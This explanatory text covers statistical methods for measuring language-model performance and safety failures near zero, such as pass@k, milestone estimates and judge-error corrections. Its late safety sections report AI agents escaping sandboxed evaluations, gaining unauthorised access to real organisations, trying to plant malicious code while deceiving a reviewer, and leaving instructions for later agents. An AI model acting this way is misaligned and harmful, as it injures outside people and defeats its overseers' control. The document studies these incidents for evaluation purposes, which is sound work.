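*Bits per byte* turns the probability into a measure that works for answers of any length:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes).

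Lower scores are better. "Canberra" is eight bytes long, so its score in the example improves from 0.96 to 0.29. The measure is most useful for long answers that a small model would never produce. If the probability of a 100-byte maths solution rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, the model will still fail the problem in practice, but its score improves from 1.00 to 0.66. The score also depends on how well the model predicts the wording of the reference solution, so a model that would solve the problem in a different way may look worse than it is.

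A continuous measure isn't always steadier than accuracy. Madaan and colleagues calculated how consistently each score improved during training, with 1 meaning it never fell. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure raised this figure from 0.79 to 0.98 on the programming benchmark HumanEval, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K.

### Completing an answer instead of choosing a letter

Small models may also fail a multiple-choice test because they can't use the format. In the standard version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model has to pick A, B, C or D. In the completion version, the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

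| MMLU results for the ten 7-billion-parameter models | Choosing a letter | Completing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Typical variation between seeds, in percentage points | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Consistency of improvement during training | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Models that seemed to have learned nothing improved steadily on the completion version. Some of the 37.5% may come from shortcuts, and an options-only baseline would help measure how much.

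Madaan and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, for longer. Its score on the letter version jumped at around 800 billion tokens and from then on was higher than its score on the completion version. The jump appeared under both accuracy and a continuous metric, so it was real, but the model had probably known many of the answers beforehand and suddenly learned to match them to letters. This may explain part of the MMLU jump that Wei and colleagues reported, and part of the bend that Du and colleagues found. It can't explain everything, because GSM8K has no answer letters and shows a bend too. Du and colleagues also point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved from the start. They suspect that the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

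For finished models, the letter version is usually the better test. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 78.7% on it and 60.6% on the completion version. Across 70 models, scores on the two versions were closely correlated (0.92). A developer can therefore use the completion version to compare small models, but shouldn't treat its scores as forecasts of a large model's score on the standard test.

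### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues, most of whom work at Ai2, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance whether a benchmark is useful at a given model size. They evaluated 465 models (their abstract gives 375) on 30 benchmarks and defined two quantities:

- *Signal* is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by the group's average score.
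- *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

Training a model many times to measure how much its benchmark scores vary is expensive, so the variation between its last few checkpoints is used as an estimate. In a test with 20 models of 1 billion parameters each, the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the variation caused by changing the seed or the order of the data.

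Measuring signal as a gap between models matters near the floor. Madaan and colleagues had instead divided the average score by its standard deviation across seeds. Under a continuous metric, this ratio was 348 for MMLU, although the models' average probability for the right option was 0.251, almost exactly chance. The ratio would be infinite for a score that never moved from chance, even though a developer could learn nothing from that score.

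Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal and noise on their own were poor predictors. The experiment used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Developers often need to predict the ranking of much larger models, so the result may overstate how well the ratio works in practice.

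If 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only through noise, the gap between the best and worst would still average about four times the noise, giving a ratio of about four. For models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.9 on Minerva MATH, so these scores are no evidence that the benchmarks could separate the models.

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving the ratio, and switching to bits per byte helped most. The table shows how the switch affected the ratio for models with 1 billion parameters, and how it affected decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters predict the larger models' ranking. "Usual" means the benchmark's normal metric.

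| Benchmark | Ratio, usual | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
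| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but it uses the same metric for small and large models. The 90.0% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models' bits per byte predict larger models' bits per byte, which is easier than predicting which large model will solve more problems. A developer who cares about solved problems would need to check separately whether models with lower bits per byte solve more of them, using models large enough to solve some.

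The other two changes had smaller effects:

- Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks when they used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters.
- Keeping only the subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on MMLU, using just 16 of its 57 subjects. On AutoBencher, a benchmark of machine-written questions, keeping six subtasks raised it by 5 points.

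*Signal and Noise*, a summary on Ai2's website, takes the second result as evidence that the quality of an evaluation set matters more than its size. Heineman and colleagues suggest that low ratios may point to badly made questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven on average, and of ten or more about 8% of the time.

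### Choosing items with weak models

Educational testers often drop questions that don't separate strong students from weak ones. Madaan and colleagues tried the same with language models, calculating each item's *discrimination* as the correlation between success on that item and a model's overall score. They found that items that discriminated well among weaker models often did not do so among stronger ones. This is partly because an item that every weak model fails can't distinguish between them, though it may be one of the best items for comparing strong models. A developer who removed such items after testing small models would make the benchmark less useful for building a large one.

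Removing up to 20% of items by this method made scores only slightly steadier and also shifted models' average accuracy. A published method that uses item response theory to shrink a benchmark to 100 items estimated average scores fairly well, but it increased the variation between seeds from 0.41 to 1.16 percentage points on GSM8K and from 0.21 to 2.06 on HellaSwag. In the worst case, about 12% of comparisons between two models gave the opposite result from the full benchmark. Some of this comes from using fewer items, since HellaSwag has more than 10,000, but the added variation still makes a one-point difference between two datasets much harder to detect.

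### Predicting GPT-4's coding scores

OpenAI used small models to predict a large model's success rate directly. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, which OpenAI recorded before training had finished. The forecast came from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. OpenAI fitted the curve

−E[log(pass rate)] = α*C*^(−*k*),

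where *C* is the computing power used in training, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and *k* are positive constants. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress near the floor has a large influence on the fit.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The forecast was weakest for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

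This is good evidence that pass rates can rise predictably even when small models rarely succeed. But the method works only if every model in the fit has a pass rate above zero on every problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The result therefore doesn't cover problems that the small models never solved, where a sudden jump would be hardest to rule out.

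## Measuring success rates too low for ordinary runs

A model that fails every task on a benchmark may still be able to solve some of them occasionally. If a model solves each of 120 tasks once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will score 0% about 99% of the time when given one attempt per task. Even a model with a 1% chance on every task will score 0% about 30% of the time.

Such low rates matter when it is practical to make many attempts and someone can check the results. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask a model for 1,000 versions of a program and keep one that passes. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance needs 10,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. Neither rate is much use if the model gets only one attempt or nobody can recognise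 a correct answer.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeContests with one attempt per problem. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 7.1%.

### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

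pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they make *n* attempts and count the successes, *c*. It is tempting to put *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator is instead

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

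where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds on two of ten attempts and an evaluator wants to estimate pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Using p = 2/10 in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%.

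Estimates of pass@*k* can be far off near the floor. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). If an evaluator makes 100 attempts and substitutes the observed success rate for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the estimate will average only 47%. The standard estimator is right on average, but when the number of attempts equals *k*, it can only return 0% or 100% for a single task. It becomes precise only with more attempts or when averaged over many tasks.

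The standard estimator also needs at least *k* attempts per task, so an evaluator who can run only 100 can't use it to estimate pass@1,000. If every attempt fails, the estimator gives zero for every *k*.

### Many attempts at a guessable question

When a model can guess the answer to a question, pass@k mostly reflects the number of attempts. A random guesser on four-option questions has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@4 of 68% and a pass@10 of 94%. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and always repeats its first choice has a pass@k of 60% for every *k*, so the guesser overtakes it at the fourth attempt.

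Random guessing can also succeed on questions with open answers, though it takes more attempts than on multiple-choice questions. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of guessing the right one within 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to do so within 10,000. A fair comparison would give a null agent the same number of attempts as the model being tested.

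This makes one of Brown and colleagues' results hard to interpret. On the competition problems in MATH, the score of the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The grader checked only the final answer, and many answers to such problems are small numbers. Brown and colleagues did look for lucky answers in a different setting. They read 105 correct solutions by a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to the easier school problems in GSM8K, and over 90% used sound reasoning. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. This supports the Llama results on GSM8K, but it is little evidence about a much weaker model on harder problems.

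Repeated attempts also multiply grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a system that is always wrong will almost certainly be marked correct at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. Their results were similar after they removed those problems. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

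A correct answer is useful only if someone can find it among the wrong ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used automatic methods to pick one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% correct. Pass@k therefore describes what a user with a perfect checker could achieve, which makes it a better estimate for someone using a proof checker than for a student choosing from a page of candidate answers.

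### Sampling until the model succeeds

A fixed number of attempts is wasteful on easy tasks and often too small for hard ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PassUntil, which keeps sampling until the model has succeeded *r* times. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 4,000th attempt gets an estimate of 1/4,000, or 0.025%.

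In practice, *r* was set to 1 or 2, and attempts were usually capped at about 100,000. Because of this cap, the method's resolution is infinite only in theory. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 would reach the cap without a single success 37% of the time.

Small values of *r* also make the estimates noisy and biased upwards. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.69%, because an early success produces a very high value. With *r* = 2, using 1/(*K* − 1) instead of 2/*K* would remove this bias. The bias affects all models, so it can't turn a flat trend into a rising one, but it can change how steep the rise looks.

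Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where ordinary tests would have given the smaller models zero, PassUntil found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with size. These rates closely followed the curve

success rate = exp(−*cN*^(−α)),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are positive constants.

They then fitted a separate curve for each problem, using results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the largest model's success rate. If the small models solved a problem too rarely to fit a curve, they inferred the success rate from how well the models predicted the reference answer.

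| Task | Predicted | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (film titles from emoji), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four, and the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, an ordinary test would probably have shown nothing on the last two tasks, so predicting a rate of about 0.3% to within a fifth is a real improvement.

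On five of eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples, success rates rose smoothly but accelerated faster than the curve allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so the start of the trend is still unknown. Hu and colleagues show that multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration if each step follows their curve, because the hardest step would eventually slow progress. They suggest that larger models develop a second, more effective way of doing the task. A formula based on this idea fits the data better, but it has more adjustable parameters, and they didn't look for the two mechanisms inside the models.

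PassUntil only works where random guessing scores about zero. For the Emoji Movie task, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce them by chance.

### How pass@k grows when tasks differ in difficulty

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance across a benchmark usually shrinks much more slowly. The table compares two made-up benchmarks on which a model has the same pass@1. In the first, the model's success rate is 2.8% on every task. In the second, it is 10% on a quarter of the tasks, 1% on another quarter, 0.1% on the next and 0.01% on the last.

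| Attempts per task | Equal tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% |

With mixed tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts brings another group within reach. Brown and colleagues saw similar slow, steady growth on most of their benchmarks. It often approximately followed a *power law*,

−log(pass@k) ≈ *ak*^(−*b*),

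where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Once pass@k is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. There were exceptions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't follow the curve closely on a set of formal proofs, and none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law appears for large *k* when the density of tasks with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *b* = 1 and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. If *b* = 0.3, very hard tasks are much more common, and ten times as many attempts only halve the number unsolved.

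"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" confirmed on 128 MATH problems that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, even though the average followed a power law. The same pattern appeared in repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke its rules sooner than a power law would predict, and it had no prompts with extremely low success rates.

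A power law can't continue forever on a finite benchmark. Eventually only the hardest task is left, and the average either improves exponentially or, if that task is impossible for the model, stops improving.

### Predicting many attempts from few

The simplest way to predict pass@1,000 from 100 attempts per task is to plot pass@k for smaller *k* on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with this method. All the points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The benchmark may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at values of *k* beyond the data.

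Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculated pass@k from it. With n attempts per task, they couldn't measure rates below 1/n, so they required the distribution to match the number of tasks with no successes. On simulated data with a known power law, this method's error in the estimated exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line.

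Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that this method makes tasks look harder than they are because it sorts the observed success rates into bins. Their replacement uses no bins. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and finds the curve that makes the observed counts of successes most probable. They used budgets of about 1 to 100 attempts per task to predict results for 10 to 1,000 attempts, then checked the predictions against 10,000 separate attempts per task. The new method did as well as or better than the earlier ones for every model, budget and value of *k* they tried.

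The new method also allows the number of attempts to vary by task. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task that looks hardest, since a task with a 25% success rate contributes almost no uncertainty to pass@100. In simulations, this allocation helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones. On real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate its benefit from the benefit of the better fit.

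No fitting method can recover information that the attempts don't contain. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and never solves 60 of them. If its success rate were 1 in 1,000 on each of the 60, it would still fail all 600 attempts 55% of the time, but with 10,000 attempts per task it would solve nearly all of them. If the 60 tasks are impossible for it, its score will stay at 40%. A beta distribution rules out impossible tasks because it gives every task some chance of success. Predictions far beyond the data therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The methods also assume that attempts are independent, so they don't cover a model that learns from its failures.

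### Multiplying success rates across milestones

Evaluators can afford to run a short programming problem ten thousand times, but usually not a task that takes an agent several hours. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to estimate low success rates on such long tasks.

The first is the *milestone method*. Evaluators divide a task into steps that an agent must complete in order. They start the agent at each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. They then multiply these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

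Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent completes each one 10% of the time after reaching the one before, for an overall success rate of 1 in 1,000. In 100 runs of the whole task, the agent would probably never succeed. If each milestone were instead tested separately in 100 runs, starting from where the previous one was completed, the agent would complete each about ten times. Multiplying the three rates would then give an estimate of the overall rate that is typically off by about half its value. Both methods take a similar amount of computation, because each of the separate runs covers only part of the task.

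Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that milestones reduce the variance of the estimate or leave it unchanged, as long as the agent must complete them all in order. In the example, the variance is about 34 times lower than with 100 complete runs.

They then tested the method on ten tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only the right final answer. The table shows six of the tasks.

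| Task | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume calculation | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales analysis | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task, the first in the table. That rate came from a single success in 100 runs, so the miss may be due to chance. Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and the measured rate was outside the interval on seven. On two of those seven, the miss was less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs, but the gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon calculation are far too large to be noise.

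The estimates are too low because agents can also reach the right answer by other routes, such as doing the steps in a different order, and the milestone method doesn't count these successes. If an agent succeeds by the planned route 0.1% of the time and by another route 1% of the time, the estimate will be one-eleventh of the true rate, even with unlimited runs. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, and expect larger errors on open-ended work such as debugging a large program. Only one of their ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so the results provide little direct evidence about the rare successes that the method is meant to measure.

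### When an agent fails at every milestone

Phuong and colleagues gave agents built on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each agent failed all ten of its unaided runs at every milestone. From each agent's 40 failures, the researchers calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on its chance of completing the whole task in one trial. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have given a limit of only about 9%. The much lower figure depends on assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones.

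In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that what the same record implies about an agent that keeps trying depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. The record is consistent with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at each of the four milestones, if the rates are equal. At that rate, an agent that returns to the start after every failure has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts at individual milestones. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in those 100 attempts and has a 98% chance of getting them.

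The record can show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but within only ten attempts if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better in real use than from the evaluators' prepared starting points, and that it has no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone runs don't test the first assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the second.

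### Letting an expert choose the next step

When an agent can't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turn to their second method, *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model proposes *N* possible actions, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position *i*, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

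1 / (*i*(*i* + 1)).

If an expert chooses the first, second and first actions on the list over three steps, the result is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%. The idea is that an expert who has to look further down the list is giving the model more help.

The expert method is flawed because it halves the estimate even when the expert takes the agent's first proposed action. If every action the agent might propose at each of ten steps would work, the agent needs no help, but its estimated success rate is at most 1/1,024. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks comes close to this case. The agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, over eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would give (1/256).

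The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks under outcome grading and bore little relation to the measured rates. They were too low even though Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the averages, which could only have raised the estimates. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could do something dangerous.

No rescaling formula can turn the estimates into success rates, because adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", lowers its estimate without making the task harder. With enough of these steps, an easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one. The method can still show what a model can do with a little guidance, though an expert has to review several proposals at every step. Højmark and colleagues suggest estimating success rates by adapting other techniques for simulating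 rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, but they did not test any.

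## Safety tests on which a near-zero rate is the good result

A zero on a safety test gives developers much less reason to look for faults in the test than a zero on a capability benchmark, because it is the result they hoped for. Yet many faults push a safety score towards zero. The scenarios may give the model no incentive to misbehave, the grader may miss subtle misconduct, or the software may crash before the model can act. A null agent, which does nothing, gets a perfect result on most safety tests.

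### What zero failures in 300 runs rules out

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If the same limit applied to a million uses, it would allow roughly 9,900 failures.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate gets this result |
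|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | almost zero |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | almost zero |

The true rate could be well below the limit, or even zero. But a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would usually pass the 300-run test and then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. An evaluator would need about 58 million clean runs to show that a million uses have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure.

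These limits apply to real use only if the test runs resemble it and, in particular, give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

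The models could get out only because of a misconfiguration, so most of the 141,006 runs may have given them no opportunity to do so. If 300 runs had the misconfiguration, for example, the rate among those runs would be 1%.

### When most flags are false alarms

Evaluators often use a language model or another automatic detector to search transcripts for bad behaviour. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean transcripts it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

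Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs we would expect the following:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaves | 100 | 90 |
| Model behaves well | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. If the developer eliminated the behaviour, the observed rate would fall only to 1.00%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 205,000 runs of each version.

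If people read all 1,089 flagged transcripts, they can throw out the false alarms and find the 90 real cases. The ten cases the detector missed are much harder to find because they are among 98,911 unflagged transcripts. Someone who read 300 of those at random would have a 97% chance of finding none of the ten.

### Correcting the observed rate

The formula for a benchmark score with grading errors applies here too. With a true rate θ, a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the observed rate is *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

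θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for cases where a language model is the judge. In the example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

The correction is exact here only because the example assumes that we know the detector's error rates. In practice, evaluators estimate them from human-labelled transcripts. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 clean transcripts, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.54% to 1.83%.

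| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 90% | 0.61% |
| 1.00% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 1.00% | 70% | 0.13% |
| 1.83% | 90% | −0.84% |

Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, because a rate can't be negative. After 100,000 test runs and 1,000 labels, they would know only that the true rate was between zero and about 0.6%.

The sensitivity matters much less than the false-alarm rate. If the three inputs are estimated independently, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

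[Var(*p*) + (1 − θ)² Var(*f*) + θ² Var(*s*)] / (*s* − *f*)².

When θ is close to zero, the last term in the brackets almost vanishes, so an evaluator who expects a low rate should label mostly clean transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for allocating these labels and a confidence interval for the corrected rate. However the labels are allocated, an evaluator would need about 190,000 labelled clean transcripts to know the rate in the example to within 0.05 percentage points.

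The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, *s* − *f*, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If a detector flags 30% of bad transcripts and 10% of clean ones, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

The same problems arise outside safety testing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments were similar. Its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%. An observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 4.5% if the false-alarm rate were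 1.1%, and to zero if it were 9.0%. To account for this uncertainty, the study resampled the classifier's error rates when calculating its intervals.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had even less data. For MovieLens, a film dataset, it estimated specificity from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction can't help when a detector with low sensitivity flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer transactions, and concluded from a batch with no flags that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. That conclusion would be slightly too strong if the judge caught a random fifth of failures, because no flags in 300 runs would still rule out true rates above about 5%. But the judge's recall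 was measured across failure patterns, so it may have caught some kinds reliably and always missed others, and no number of runs without flags can limit the rate of a kind it always misses.

### Actions and runs in AISI's test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks to measure their hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceive the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

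| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rate should be calculated by counting runs, which gives 10 in 122, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs to get 16% would be a mistake, because actions in the same run are not independent. An agent that has created one false identity is much more likely to create another. The number of actions also depends on how reviewers divide up a long episode.

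The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 2% for 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35. Treating each action as a separate run would lower the p-value to 0.05%, making the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The interval is therefore too narrow and the 2% p-value too low, though we can't say by how much without knowing which runs influenced each other.

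The 8.2% isn't an estimate of how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended task. The other five models may also misbehave sometimes. Their 44 clean runs are compatible with a pooled rate of up to 6.6%, and a single model with nine clean runs could have a rate of up to 28%.

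AISI discovered this behaviour because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. The evaluation had no monitoring designed to catch it as it happened. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar cases, since the absence of reported cases is weak evidence if nobody was checking for them.

### A laboratory trial that ended near the floor

Safety researchers also hope to find that access to a model makes no difference to people's ability to do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language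 models.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given 90% power, and about 45 people would have succeeded, but only nine did. Because five of them were in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13 successes for a significant result.

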